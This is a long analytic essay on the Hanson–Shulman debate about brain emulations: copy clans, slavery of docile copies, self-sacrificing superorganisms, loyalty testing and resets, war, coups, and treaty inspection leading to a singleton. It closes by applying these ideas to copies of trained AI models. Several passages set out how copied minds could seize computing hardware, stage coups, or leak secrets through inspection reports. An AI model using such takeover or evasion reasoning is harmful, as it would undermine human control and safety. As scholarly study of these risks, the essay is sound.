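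Favouritism towards insiders is the drawback of family clans that would carry over to copy clans, because it comes from loyalty, and copies have more reason to be loyal to each other than cousins do. The historical comparison is therefore a good reason to expect firms to restrict whom a clan's members may hire, but a much weaker reason to expect clans to lose their other functions. In Hanson's book, clans take back several functions that industrial-era families gave up, including finance and liability. A clan's extra cooperation helps a lot with the training problem, for example, because without it the investor may never recover the 10 million.

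### Owners instead of clans

Caplan doubts that copies would form clans. His view that employers would copy docile, "robot-like" people barely affects Hanson's wage argument, but it would make most of the clan's institutions pointless. He tested the book by commenting on five randomly chosen pages. Where Hanson describes how clans would serve labour markets, Caplan answers that these docile emulations would belong to their human owners' teams and own nothing, while humans would hold all the wealth. In the training example, the owner would decide how many lawyers to run and keep the 100 a day.

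He argued in a later post on Econlib that most people would not regard emulations as human, so the law would not either. Humans would at first decide whom to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in, and without moral or legal barriers, self-interest would lead them to choose slavery. Owners could test what each worker can do, which would remove the main practical reason for treating workers better. Human control would then last, because owners would breed emulations for docility, as farmers do with animals, and docile workers rarely organise a revolt. In Bet On It's *Robin's Turing Test*, he adds that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend resources frightening them.

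In the Overcoming Bias post *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate rights. An owner can hold all three, as on a plantation, or leave a slave some discretion and income. He can also hold a debt and let the debtor choose her job and home, or sell the rights back to her and her friends. Hanson thinks full control suits a few simple jobs, but that emulations would mostly do complex work in which motivation matters and sabotage is easy. For that work, he concludes, "Debt should be good enough." His clan contract, which takes half the lawyer's wages and lets her look for her own work, closely resembles the debt arrangement.

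Hanson's historical evidence is weaker. He wrote that slaves were usually a minority, making up about 10 percent of the population in the Roman Empire and the American South. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that some statements in the review were wrong. A reply on Overcoming Bias, evidently Hanson's, says that the 10 percent was for the whole United States. In the slave states, the share was about a third in 1860. The correction matters less than it might, because no ancient owner could make a million copies of one good slave. Hanson concedes that if slavery were legal, copies of a single enslaved emulation could fill every job in which slavery was the most efficient arrangement.

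Hanson also denies that docility is valuable. Personality researchers classify it under passivity, which correlates most strongly with neuroticism, and neurotic people are less productive. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, he writes that the most productive people he knows are not remotely robot-like, and asks Caplan to name any who are. But an owner cares about how much he can keep as well as how much a worker produces. An independent lawyer who does work worth 200 a day and charges 200 earns her employer nothing. A docile lawyer whose work is worth 180 earns her owner 80 a day once he has recovered the cost of her training. If the law allows slavery, Caplan's owners have a reason to choose her even though she is the worse lawyer. Hanson usually argues that low wages leave slave owners little profit, but that argument is also weakest in the trades where a clan would otherwise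 collect a large share of the pay.

Much therefore depends on the law at the start. In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson points out that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must either expect others to treat them as human afterwards or die against their will. Since they would be successful people in a world that forbids slavery, he thinks they would volunteer only if they expected decent treatment. This is a good argument about the first volunteers, but it covers their later copies only while the law stays the same, and Hanson says he can't promise that attitudes to slavery won't change.

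Caplan's human owners would also have difficulty supervising emulations that run much faster than they do. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, estimates that if an owner checked on his workers once a day, ordinary emulations would work for three or four of their own years between checks, about as long as the longest sea voyages of a few centuries ago. The fastest managers would work for something like millennia. He expects that a company under close human control would be too static to compete with one whose managers had more discretion. Managers with that discretion would be free to hire their own copies.

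## Whether competition favours ever larger groups of loyal copies

Hanson expects firms and cities to hold clans in check. Shulman expects competition to push the other way, because groups whose members will give up their lives for one another could outbid everybody else for hardware. Shulman does not number the steps of his argument, but it comes to five claims:

1. Groups whose members accept deletion for a shared aim get more work out of the same hardware than people who look after themselves.
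2. Where pay only just covers the rent on hardware, even a modest advantage lets such a group outbid its rivals, who then can't afford to run.
3. Superorganisms therefore come to make up most of the emulations in an unregulated market.
4. A country that forbids them falls behind one that doesn't, first in wealth and then in military power, until it drops the ban or loses control of its future.
5. Superorganisms therefore prevail everywhere, unless some worldwide authority can control the competition.

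### Tight groups and enormous ones

None of these claims implies a particular group size. All five would hold whether ten billion emulations belonged to a million superorganisms of ten thousand members each or to a single one. Discussions of the paper often fail to distinguish these two possibilities. On LessWrong, the forum that hosted most of the debate, the wiki entry by Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala argues that because copying is almost free, a superorganism of trillions could share one goal, and that a self-sacrificing subgroup would soon dominate it. Cheap copying makes trillions of copies possible, and selection gives some reason to expect self-sacrifice, but neither is a reason to expect trillions of copies to serve the same aim.

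Hanson also reads Shulman as predicting "one or a few" superorganisms, and much of *Shulman On Superorgs* argues against that prediction. He says that even if the benefits of sharing values outweigh the drawbacks, organisations should become only a bit larger than they are now. But Shulman still writes of "numerous superorganisms" after competition has had its effect. In his account, a single world order then arises through treaties that joint teams of copies enforce, not through one group outgrowing the rest. Hanson is right that competition alone doesn't produce a group the size of a civilisation, but Shulman's five claims don't require one.

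Hanson disagrees with the other side less about small groups than the tone of the exchange suggests. In a note at the end of his post, he accepts that all the workers doing some range of tasks may be copies of one intensely trained emulation, and that they will find it easier to agree on values and so coordinate a bit better. He thinks the economics of training determines the size of such a group. If clients need 3 million contract lawyers and all of them are copies of one trainee, then 0.03 percent of a population of ten billion shares her values. Their loyalty would be a by-product of clients hiring the best lawyer, and the group would stop growing when clients had enough lawyers.

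### Whether shared aims produce coordinated work

Hanson's first objection to the productivity claim is that people can share every value and still coordinate badly. Suppose ten copies of the contract lawyer face ten urgent contracts. They all want every contract checked, but they can't talk to each other. If they think exactly alike, they all pick up the same one. If each chooses at random, they cover between six and seven of the ten on average. Ten strangers who dislike each other would cover all ten if a manager handed out the files.

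Devotion alone may not be enough, but Shulman's copies can have a manager too. His argument requires only that they do better than selfish workers with the same manager. He thinks they would, partly because they would let fresher copies replace them, and perhaps even more because operators could keep improving them through mass experiments in training. They could also coordinate where the law can't help, as in preventing piracy or acting in politics. Where courts do work, though, Hanson argues that contracts could capture most of the productivity gains. Superorganisms would then be competing with contract workers who are nearly as productive, and a 100 percent lead over an ordinary emulation might be only a 5 percent lead over those workers.

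Hanson also suspects that Shulman thinks of a mind's values as a small file, which a large system could easily store in each of its parts. He doubts that anyone could separate the values of a large mind from the rest of it. Even if he is right, this would not undermine Shulman's argument, at least for copies of one emulation, though one reader in the LessWrong thread about Hanson's post thought this point alone would. Shulman doesn't mention such a file in his paper, and his method works without one, because an operator who copies a whole saved state copies the values with it, wherever in the brain they are.

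The objection does matter when a group needs different kinds of people. Suppose the best contract lawyer comes from one scanned woman and the best ship surveyor from another. To give the surveyor the lawyer's loyalties, an engineer would have to find them in the lawyer's brain and write them into the surveyor's, and Hanson assumes that emulated brains are too poorly understood for that. The group can train a copy of the lawyer as a surveyor and accept worse surveys, or it can admit the surveyor and accept a member with her own aims. Each new trade forces the same choice, so a group that insists on common values accepts worse work in more trades as it spreads across the economy. This is probably the best argument for Hanson's position on scale.

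He also argues that extra loyalty would have drawbacks even within one trade. Genes and culture have long shaped people to fit into strongly loyal teams, so he infers that pushing minds closer to a "borg" ideal would weaken other abilities, such as mental agility. But ancestral teammates had separate children who competed for food and mates, and a person who gave everything to the team would have left fewer descendants than one who held something back. This is enough to explain the limits of human loyalty, even if greater loyalty would not reduce mental agility. Emulations multiply by being copied, so a copy that gives way to other copies of the same emulation can leave as many successors with its dispositions as one that doesn't.

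### What it costs to find drift

Hanson expects that when parts of a large system adapt to different local circumstances, their values will also change independently, and he thinks it might be expensive to detect and remove the differences. Shulman relies on tests and regular resets, which are cheap per worker only when many copies share the same tested state. If an operator wants to see 30,000 refusals of a staged bribe before she trusts a saved state, and each test takes an hour, the tests use 1,250 days of running time. If 10,000 copies of that state then work for a year each, testing adds about 0.03 percent to the cost of their hardware. If only a hundred do, it adds more than 3 percent. For a single lawyer whose experience no other copy shares, the tests take over three times as long as the year of work they are meant to protect. This method therefore makes it easier to keep large numbers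 of interchangeable workers loyal than managers and inventors, whose value lies in what they alone have learned.

A reader on LessWrong replied to Hanson that "light travels fast, and information is cheap", so the parts of a large system would pool what they know rather than evolve separately. In what is evidently his reply, Hanson explained that by "independent" he meant only that nobody could perfectly predict one part by looking at the others. The reader thought perfect prediction was too strict a test, since he couldn't perfectly predict one of his own cells either, and added that a large society could tolerate rebels as long as they stayed too few or too weak to threaten it.

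If emulations run fast, communication would seem slower to them than the reader supposes. A message to the other side of the Earth and back takes about a fifth of a second through optical fibre. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would wait a little over three minutes for the answer, which is manageable. At a million times human speed, she would wait more than two days and may have to decide without it. The point about rebels is stronger. Perfect agreement isn't necessary, and Hanson's reply doesn't show that drift would grow large enough to matter. But cells also illustrate the danger, because a cancer starts with one cell that stops cooperating and copies itself. A rebel who can copy herself is dangerous for the same reason, unlike a rebel lawyer who controls no spare hardware.

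Other readers added less. In the older thread, *[link] Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, one called the paper an object lesson in taking ideas seriously, and another attributed Hanson's approach to "Individualism Bias". In the later thread, Hanson again suggested that Shulman's institute had influenced the paper. The charges of bias and influence may both be fair, but neither shows an error in the other side's reasoning.

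### When a small advantage is enough

The outbidding claim depends on how close wages are to subsistence. Suppose hardware rents for 50 a day, an ordinary emulated lawyer earns exactly that, and a superorganism gets 10 percent more work out of each machine. As its copies fill the market, the price of an ordinary day's work falls to about 45.50. A lawyer who depends on her wages is then 4.50 a day short of her rent. If she has saved 1,000, she can cover the gap for about seven months.

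If instead she had been earning 100 a day, the same competition would cut her earnings to about 91, and she could carry on indefinitely. Hanson's estimate that most wages would be within a factor of four of hardware costs is consistent with either case. Shulman also limits the claim to self-concerned emulations who depend on wages. One who owns her computer can keep running on it, though she gives up the rent that a superorganism would pay her.

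Superorganisms could still become the majority by growing faster, without driving anyone out, but how long this takes depends on the size of their advantage. If they begin as one emulation in a thousand and their numbers grow 10 percent a month faster than everybody else's, they reach half the population in about six years. With a lead of 1 percent a month they need 58 years, and something else might well end the emulation economy first. It therefore matters how much better devotion works than well-drafted contracts. A gap of a few percent is decisive at bare subsistence, but may matter very little if wages are higher.

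### A country that forbids them

Shulman grants that a government could regulate the market, but suspects that it would have difficulty enforcing the rules without emulated police officers, "perhaps superorganisms for value stability". A country that banned superorganisms might then have to keep one to enforce the ban. The ban would still limit them, since a police force of loyal copies would be much smaller than a labour market full of them.

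He expects the ban to fail mainly because other countries would not impose one, and in an economy that doubles in weeks, a small difference in growth soon becomes a large difference in power. Suppose two countries start with equal output and a ban halves one country's growth rate. If its rival doubles every month, the rival has 64 times the output after one year. If the rival doubles every year, as the better-supported estimates of a fully automated economy suggest, the same lead takes twelve years. That would give the government time to negotiate, or to find a rule that slows growth less. For example, it could forbid groups that demand unconditional sacrifice and still allow an emulation to make hour-long copies under contract. If that rule reduced its growth rate by only a tenth, the rival would be 7 percent larger after one year and twice as large after ten.

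Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, similarly predicts that some countries will put their whole economies under the control of copies of one AI system and outcompete those that won't. Both predictions also assume that countries give way once they fall behind. Plenty of countries today live beside much richer ones and keep laws that reduce their output. They can do so if even a small country can afford enough defence to make it not worth conquering. Shulman thinks superorganisms would be harder to deter because they would mind casualties less, so whether countries give way depends on how copies would fight. He also allows that other governments might choose to deregulate without a war, but they would have to care more about relative power than about their reasons for passing the ban.

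One LessWrong reader complained that neither writer had discussed a "monopolies and mergers commission", which could break up any entity that grew too large. A commenter writing as the paper's author answered that such a commission would itself be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, since it could overcome any local challenge to its authority. That is true of a commission with power over the whole world, and it matches the exception in Shulman's last claim. But national competition authorities can split companies without being singletons, so against them Shulman has to rely on rivalry between countries. A world authority would not have to be a superorganism either, because, as *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) explains, a singleton can contain many independent agents with their own goals.

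### What limits the size of firms

Hanson supports his view of scale with a pattern in biology and business. Values are more integrated within one organism's brain than across a family or a species, and within a team or firm than across a nation. Winning systems often enforce loyalty on small scales but achieve much less of it on larger ones.

Larger groups do tend to be less loyal, but a family is both larger than an organism and less closely related than an organism's cells, so we can't tell from that comparison whether size or lower relatedness weakens loyalty. A human body has tens of trillions of cells that cooperate closely, and almost all of them carry the same genes. Copies of one emulation would be in a similar position for as long as they stayed alike. Firms and nations are better evidence for Hanson, because employees and citizens are mostly unrelated and firms still enforce more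 loyalty than nations do.

A reader commenting under Hanson's post argued that somebody who is loyal to a group above everything can't also be loyal to a larger whole that contains it, as when political factions put party above country. The devotion that holds the lawyers together could therefore keep them from merging with the surveyors. Selection acts on the minds that get copied, which here are lawyers who favour lawyers like themselves.

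In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom notes that large firms enjoy economies of scale, but that bureaucratic inefficiency and agency problems counteract them, including the difficulty of keeping trade secrets. An agency problem arises when someone acts on another's behalf but has different interests, as when a lawyer pads her hours. Bostrom argues that an AI system could avoid a sizeable share of these inefficiencies, because its parts need not have preferences that differ from those of the whole. It would also have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to bribe or hire away. He makes the same point about a "copy clan", which he defines as a group of nearly identical programs that share a common goal. A clan in Hanson's sense has only a common ancestor, and would have to acquire a common goal through selection and testing.

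Wei Dai lists other costs of differing aims inside a company, such as auditing, costly displays of commitment, and deals that fail because one side hides information. He thinks workers aligned with one chief executive would remove almost all internal coordination costs, and that, as far as efficiency goes, copies of a single system might as well run everything.

How far this goes depends on how much of a firm's waste comes from differing aims. Suppose a firm has a million workers and each manager supervises ten people, so that instructions pass through six layers. If each layer carries out nine tenths of what the layer above wants, the firm achieves 53 percent of what its owner intended. If half of each layer's loss comes from people pursuing their own interests and half from misunderstanding, workers who fully shared the owner's aims would remove the first half, raising the total to about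 74 percent.

A firm ten times larger needs a seventh layer, which means an ordinary firm loses another 10 percent of its output and the loyal firm only 5. If the extra size saves 7 percent, through cheaper training for example, only the loyal firm should grow. But it should also stop once another tenfold increase saves less than 5 percent. It would have reason to keep growing indefinitely only if shared aims removed nearly all of the loss. Hanson's expectation of somewhat larger organisations is consistent with Bostrom's claim that loyal parts avoid a sizeable share of the waste, but not with Wei Dai's claim that they avoid almost all of it.

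Several causes of misunderstanding would remain among emulations. A chief executive could still read only so many reports, and a lawyer in a branch office would still notice things about a client that she couldn't put into a report. Since nobody can merge two copies' memories, the chief executive couldn't simply absorb what a thousand copies of herself had learned that day.

Another advantage of size, which Wei Dai also mentions, comes from merging monopolies in different industries. In an invented example, every ship charter needs a lawyer from one clan and a surveyor from another. Each costs 20 to run, and the number of charters clients buy each day is 100 minus the total price. If each clan sets its own price to maximize its profit, both charge 40, clients buy 20 charters, and each clan earns 400. A merged clan would charge 70 for the pair, sell 30 charters and earn 900, so clients would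 pay less and the clans would have another 100 to share.

Two separate clans can get the same result by contract if they agree how to divide the 100. Bostrom gives an example of how such bargains fail, in which two people could make a dollar together but each insists on sixty cents. A group with a single aim doesn't need to bargain over shares. But the gain comes from combining lawyers with surveyors, who are likely to be copies of different people, and common aims are hardest to arrange between such copies.

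### Evidence that would settle it

Economists could test part of the dispute now, without emulations, by measuring how much firms grew in industries where new technology suddenly made it cheap to watch what employees do. If firms grew severalfold, differing aims were probably the main limit on their size, and groups of loyal copies could be expected to grow far larger than today's companies. Modest growth would suggest that information and attention are the more important limits, as Hanson's position requires. The test is imperfect, because watching employees stops them from cheating without making them care about the firm.

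Answering the rest of the question would require working copies. An operator could train copies of one emulation in a hundred trades and then repeat the loyalty tests on each. If a year in a new trade changed what a copy would sacrifice for the group no more than a year in its old trade did, one clan could spread across many trades, and the main obstacle to very large groups would be the loss of skill from using one kind of mind for everything. If the copies' loyalties diverged with training, groups would probably stay within a trade.

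In an emulation economy, the clearest comparison would be between places with good courts and places without them. Hanson's argument implies that clans relying on contracts would compete successfully wherever courts enforce contracts, and that superorganisms would have an advantage mainly among pirates and in politics. Shulman's implies that superorganisms would gain on clans under good courts as well. The size of the winning groups would be separate evidence. If a typical superorganism stopped growing once it had filled one kind of job, Shulman could be right about all five of his claims and Hanson could still be right about scale.

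## War, policing and world government by copies

Shulman uses an imagined war to explain why superorganisms would be harder to deter than other societies. He also expects their members to make governments far stronger at home and to make treaties enforceable between governments that distrust each other.

### A war that kills nine tenths of the winners

Suppose two powers hold weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first destroys the other completely, but the victim's retaliation kills 90 percent of the attacker's inhabitants. If those inhabitants care mainly about themselves, almost nothing they could win would justify a 90 percent risk of death. A superorganism, however, already ends its copies and replaces them with fresh ones every working day. Shulman argues that losing 90 percent of its members in a war would be no worse for the group, because it could quickly build new hardware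 from the spoils and fill it with copies.

A population cut to a tenth of its size has to double about 3.3 times to recover, because $2^{3.32} \approx 10$. If a billion copies survive out of ten billion and their numbers double every month, they reach 8 billion after three months and 10 billion about ten days later. Reason gives at least one doubling a month as Hanson's baseline for the emulation economy. At one doubling a year, the better-supported rate, recovery takes three years and four months. A human population growing by 1 percent a year would need about 230 years.

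These figures assume that the surviving tenth can grow as fast as the whole country did before the war, which requires saved states, energy and factories. Saved states are the easiest to protect, since a group can store duplicates in many places, but factories are harder. If the retaliation spares only a hundredth of them, recovery takes 6.6 doublings. If it destroys the only plants that make some essential component, growth stalls until the survivors rebuild them. Since most of the hardware would sit in a few dense cities, a handful of warheads could also cut off the cooling water and disable many machines they didn't hit. And a strike that destroys the rival completely leaves little to seize except land and raw materials.

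The attacker also falls behind any power that stayed out of the war. A third power that started out the same size is now ten times as large as the attacker, and it keeps that ratio while both grow at the same rate. The attacker could regain its old population within months and still be vulnerable to the third power. Shulman's example fits a world with exactly two powers, or one in which the attacker can strike all its rivals at once.

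The two societies also differ less than they seem to, because selfish emulations have backups too. If the contract lawyer keeps a snapshot in a bunker, she can resume after the retaliation once somebody gives her hardware. But her country has lost nine tenths of its machines, and the owners of the rest will rent them to the most productive workers they can find. A poor emulation would therefore probably never run again, though a rich one who owns machines in a safe place might accept the war.

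Deterrence also depends on who decides whether to strike. A human dictator with a deep bunker doesn't face a 90 percent chance of death even today. If he hesitates to strike, it may be because he doesn't want to rule a ruin. A country's ability to regrow in three months would ease that concern and so weaken deterrence, even where the population is not devoted to any cause. Devotion matters most where the leaders answer to the people who would die.

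### Cheap soldiers and expensive cities

In 1994 Hanson saw "no clear military implications" in copying minds beyond the risks of sudden change. A soldier with a recent backup need not fear death. If she is killed, her commander loses a body and a brain but keeps her experience and skills. Hanson regarded this as the ordinary effect of cheap labour on an army.

Cheap copies of soldiers help both sides in a war. Suppose two armies are fighting over a mine, and one soldier survives an ambush and learns how to spot the next. Her army can copy her mind that evening and field ten thousand soldiers with her experience by morning, if it has ten thousand spare bodies. The enemy can do the same with its own survivors, so the advantage goes to the side that can build bodies faster.

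Hanson added that we can infer little from copying about two things that matter more: whether attack is cheaper than defence, and how fast a country can arm compared with how fast economies grow. Shulman's example depends on the first, because he stipulates that the opening strike succeeds completely. The second could make surprise attacks easier. If economies doubled every month, a country that secretly put one month's growth into weapons would own an arsenal worth as much as all its other capital, though the economy of a rival that kept investing would by then be twice as large. At a growth rate of 3 percent a year, diverting the same amount would take more than thirty years.

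Fast emulations would have more time to think. A half-hour missile flight would feel like about three weeks to an emulation running at a thousand times human speed, long enough to check for a false alarm or to negotiate. Missiles and interceptors would move no faster than they do now.

Hanson's forecast in *The Age of Em* is more mixed. He thinks emulations' poverty makes war more likely but their age makes it less likely, since most of them would have lived for fifty subjective years or more. He also thinks their large cities suggest fewer small wars but more big ones. Emulations need not fear death, but he expects them to fear war's destruction. This is reasonable for a clan or superorganism, whose members can run only as long as it keeps its machines, power and cooling. Hanson and Shulman therefore disagree more about how quickly copies could rebuild than about what they would fear.

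Hanson also grants, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, that coordination can bring huge gains in war, but he doubts that people need shared values to achieve it. Human armies partly support him, since pay, training, punishment and comradeship have led millions of soldiers to advance under fire without sharing all their generals' goals. But Shulman's example requires a whole population to accept losses of 90 percent, and a government can't pay a selfish person enough to accept a death she expects to be final. Contracts could replace devotion only if they guaranteed each victim a new machine to run on after the war.

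### Stealing computers instead of bombing them

An attacker who wants hardware would do better to capture it than to destroy it. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, link the risk of conflict to the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. They judge emulation comparatively safe if owners can in practice enforce their rights to processor cycles (the computing steps a machine performs), but more likely to destabilise relations between states if cycles are easy to steal.

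Suppose a clan controls 1,000 machines, and each machine it controls can break into one more every day. The clan deletes the emulations it finds there and runs its own copies instead. After 20 days it controls about a billion machines. Factories that doubled its hardware every month would take 20 months to supply as many. The clan does this without bombing anyone, and the victims may not know whom to punish. In 1994 Hanson expected emulations to take precautions against the theft of their minds, such as bodies with skulls that self-destruct when somebody breaks in. He thought they might also refuse to travel as data without strong cryptography. A self-destructing skull would protect its owner's secrets and keep the thief from gaining a machine, but the owner would lose the machine too.

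Eckersley and Sandberg's advice on openness also depends on whether the computers that run emulations can be kept secure. They think open technology would make emulation safer if so, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They see some arguments that the computers can be secured, and tentatively recommend open scientific methods and free software. Attackers regularly break into today's computers, which weakens those arguments. Emulations would have far more reason to protect their machines, but attackers and defenders could each copy their best security engineer, so attacks would improve along with defenses.

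Eckersley and Sandberg also think it safer for emulation to arrive sooner, because processors would be slower then, making its effects more gradual. Hanson reached a similar conclusion in 1994, warning that a delayed and therefore more sudden transition could cause military instability. Eckersley and Sandberg think it may also help to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the initial population of emulations would be larger, but they are less sure of this.

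### Why short people don't kill tall people

In 1994 Hanson considered whether emulations might take over by force, refusing to repay their loans and seizing everyone else's property. One of his comparisons was to short people rising up and killing all the tall people. He argued that many groups could plausibly seize power if their members coordinated, but few try. Short people have tall friends, and they know that if they killed the tall people, the blond people might be next, and nobody can tell where the killing would end.

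Hanson thought violence was more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, slaves and their owners, or ethnic minorities and governments of another ethnicity. He therefore advised letting emulations live and work among ordinary people, and lend and sell through the same institutions. He warned that banishing them to space or the sea, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property would make revolt more likely.

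Fear of being the next target can deter people from joining an attack because the winners could later turn on each other. If short people defeated everyone else, they would still differ in hair colour, religion and wealth. Many clans could split too, since the lawyers who know shipping might come to fear the ones who know divorce. But a superorganism whose members all start from one tested state and return to it every week has no such divisions, so its members could attack everyone else without fearing that some of them would be next.

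Such a group would still be small. If there are a thousand clans of about equal size, each has 0.1% of the population. To win by numbers, a clan would need about 500 allies, and each ally would have to consider what the others might do after the victory. Hanson's argument holds up well here, even if each clan acts as a single bloc.

A group doesn't need a majority to seize power if its members hold the right positions. Armies have overthrown many governments despite being a small fraction of the population and having civilian friends and relatives. A clan is more like an army than a scattered group such as the world's short people, because its members know one another and can agree on a plan. Keeping a clan from dominating the police or the data centres would therefore protect its neighbours better than friendships with its members would.

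Friendship could also fail to prevent a coup because the plotters can start their fighters from states saved before the friendships formed. A lawyer who has worked beside the same surveyor for ten years might well warn him, but a copy of her saved before they met would not know him.

Humans would have even less protection. A five-minute conversation with a human would take three and a half days for an emulation running at a thousand times human speed. The emulation could keep a slower copy to spend time with human friends, but the fast copies would probably make most of the decisions. In Hanson's *The Age of Em*, humans live comfortably on the margins of the emulations' society. By his 1994 reasoning, such separation makes violence more likely, and humans would have to rely mainly on emulations' interest in keeping property rights secure for protection.

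### An army, a police force and a civil service from one saved state

Shulman expects a superorganism to copy a tested emulation state billions of times and use the copies to staff the army, the police and the bureaucracy. Regular resets would keep the copies' convictions from drifting. He imagines that a government might have one such copy for every other resident.

If every resident had her own officer running at the same speed, officers would take up half of the country's hardware, a heavy burden when most people live near subsistence. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes a method that needs less hardware, in which police spurs study private information, report only the crimes they find, and then end. If a spur needs 15 minutes to review one resident's day, a computer that runs spurs around the clock can cover 96 residents, so the police would need only about 1 percent of the hardware.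 Whatever else a spur learned would disappear with her, so innocent residents could keep their secrets from neighbours and employers, but not from the police.

Shulman says such a force could suppress weapons of mass destruction, enforce limits on copying emulations and experimenting on them, uphold a liberal democratic constitution, or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Governments today depend on thousands of officials who can change their minds. A dictatorship may fall when its generals refuse to fire on a crowd, as may a democracy when its generals turn against elections. If all the officials are copied from one saved state and repeatedly reset to it, neither government has to fear this kind of defection.

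Suppose a founding assembly staffs the police with copies of a lawyer whose copies refused to help in 30,000 staged attempts by a president to cancel an election. The police will almost certainly refuse when a real president tries it. A dictator could use the same tests to find a person whose copies never refuse an order. If he is also an emulation, he can restore himself from a younger saved state whenever his thinking becomes rigid, so his regime would not need a successor.

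Hanson also expects strong central rulers to be more feasible among emulations, because leaders can run faster than their subjects and put their own spurs in positions of trust. Rulers could reassure wary citizens with "safes". A ruler who claims that a secret threat justifies emergency powers could put a spur of herself and a spur of a sceptical citizen into a sealed computer. The citizen's spur would see the evidence, and the computer would output only a yes or no on whether it convinced him, which would keep the secret from leaking. The citizen would still have to worry that the ruler forged the evidence, since his spur couldn't leave the safe to check it.

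Tyranny would probably be easier to secure than constitutional government. A usurper in a human army has to win over officers one at a time, but in Shulman's force he only has to replace the saved state, and every officer is loyal to him after the next reset. A constitution could guard against this by requiring the force to recruit from several clans and having each monitor the others' saved states, though this would make the force somewhat less uniform.

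Even a loyal force could keep enforcing unjust laws for too long. If American officers' minds had been reset every week to a state saved in 1850, they would still be sending escaped slaves back to their owners. Officers who never change their minds can't be corrupted, but a society improves its laws partly because the people who enforce them come to doubt them.

### A treaty between governments that don't trust each other

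Superorganisms would need treaties more than human governments do. In Shulman's example of two rival superorganisms, the threat of retaliation deters neither, and each has reason to strike first. If each is equally likely to do so, war gives each an even chance of destruction and an even chance of winning the whole world but having to rebuild, while peace guarantees each half. Peace is slightly better even for a superorganism that cares only about how much it can expect to control, and much better for one that wants to be sure of surviving. Both should want to ban first-strike weapons, provided each can verify that the other complies.

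Suppose copies of the contract lawyer govern one country and copies of a ship surveyor govern the other. Neither government trusts the other's promises. Each also has reason to refuse inspectors, who would learn where its defences are and tell their own government.

Shulman proposes joint inspection teams in both countries, each including copies of both the lawyer and the surveyor. Each team runs inside an open-source program that both governments can read and that protects the copies from tampering. All members examine the same feeds from cameras and other sensors, and each has an independent way to alert the outside world if somebody breaks the treaty. Neither government therefore has to trust the other's copies, because its own copies see the same evidence and their teammates can't silence them.

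Other rules keep the inspectors from spying. They may send only short, public messages. Operators also regularly return them to a saved state, so a copy who toured a submarine base soon forgets it. A host can then admit the team anywhere in its territory without fearing that the inspectors' knowledge will help an attacker. Shulman makes one exception, allowing the coalition to use what the inspectors learned to punish a violation.

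The rule about short messages has to be strict. Twenty-nine yes-or-no signals can give a location on the Earth's surface to within about a kilometre, so an inspector who could choose between two wordings for her daily report could reveal the site of a missile base in a month. If the only permitted reports are "violation" and "no violation", she would have to raise false alarms to leak anything, and everyone would see them.

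The scheme has more trouble ensuring that what the inspectors see is real. A host that can stage convincing loyalty tests for its own copies could also show the inspectors a simulated factory with nothing illegal in it. The inspectors could bring their own cameras and run on machines that the two governments built together. But reading a program does not reveal what the chip running it does, and the host controls the building where the machines sit.

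The treaty therefore depends on computer security, which Eckersley and Sandberg also identify as the condition for safety in general. Secure computers let owners protect their hardware and inspectors trust their instruments. Without that security, a treaty is hardest to enforce, and the possibility of theft makes conflict more tempting.

A government that wants an excuse for war could also send an inspector who falsely reports a violation. The other members would deny it, and outsiders reading a few short public messages could not tell who was lying. A third country could send copies of its own people into a safe to examine the evidence, but they would need real access to the site as well as the recordings.

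### From joint inspections to a single world authority

Shulman would extend the scheme to many superorganisms by adding copies of each to the teams. If every group insists on being present everywhere, the number of inspectors grows with the number of groups. With a million sites, two groups need at least 2 million copies, and a thousand groups need at least a billion, a tenth of a population of ten billion. Smaller groups could share inspectors, but then they would have to trust one another.

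If the teams can watch every resident and stop any violation, the coalition is a singleton, even if its members keep separate governments and aims. Hanson's doubts about sharing values on a large scale matter less here, because Shulman designed the treaty for parties with different values. Hanson's more serious objection, in *The Age of Em*, is that surveillance on this scale would be hard to manage.

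The teams would protect the coalition's members from one another but might not protect anyone else. Humans and small clans could be left without inspectors of their own, while the powers that used to compete for their support enforce one set of rules together.

Shulman thinks emulations would accept such extraordinary measures partly to avoid existential risks, which Bostrom defines as outcomes that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. One such risk comes from competition. Suppose an alteration to the emulation software raises productivity by 5 percent but has a one in ten chance of destroying something the group values, such as its members' sense of humour. If groups earn barely enough to subsist, one that refuses the change may be unable to pay for its hardware once its rivals have adopted it. After 20 such alterations,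 the chance that humour has survived is about 12 percent, even though no group wanted to lose it. A singleton could prevent this by forbidding such alterations everywhere.

Shulman applies the same reasoning to space, drawing on an earlier paper by Hanson in which competing colonists evolve to spend almost everything they have on spreading faster, leaving little for lives worth living. He thinks emulations would have to form a singleton before they disperse to prevent this, since nobody could inspect or restrain colonies that are years away even at the speed of light.

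A singleton lowers these risks but raises the risk that one set of objectionable values will rule permanently. Bostrom had described a single emulation that repeatedly enhances its own intelligence and then imposes its values on the world. Superorganisms could reach a similar result without becoming more intelligent, because a group with a uniform army and police force is already hard to overthrow. Shulman concludes that superorganisms increase this danger and reduce the dangers of unrestrained competition, but he doesn't estimate which effect is larger. His treaty is somewhat safer than conquest by one group, since its members start with different values and each can expose the others.

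Competition could give emulations quite inhuman values while they were still negotiating a treaty, and the singleton would then preserve those values. Shulman suggests selecting, testing and cultivating the early emulations for benevolence, so that the groups that eventually make the treaty have values closer to human ones. Those early emulations would also have to be productive enough to survive until then, and the governments or firms selecting them would disagree about what counts as benevolent.

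## What the emulation models say about copies of trained AI systems

AI companies already do to trained models most of what Hanson and Shulman imagined operators doing to scanned people. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a company adjusts during training until the model produces useful text and actions. Anyone who has the parameters can load them onto more hardware and start another running session, called an instance. A company can start thousands of instances in an afternoon, stop them all that night, and start identical ones the next morning.

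### From scanned people to trained models

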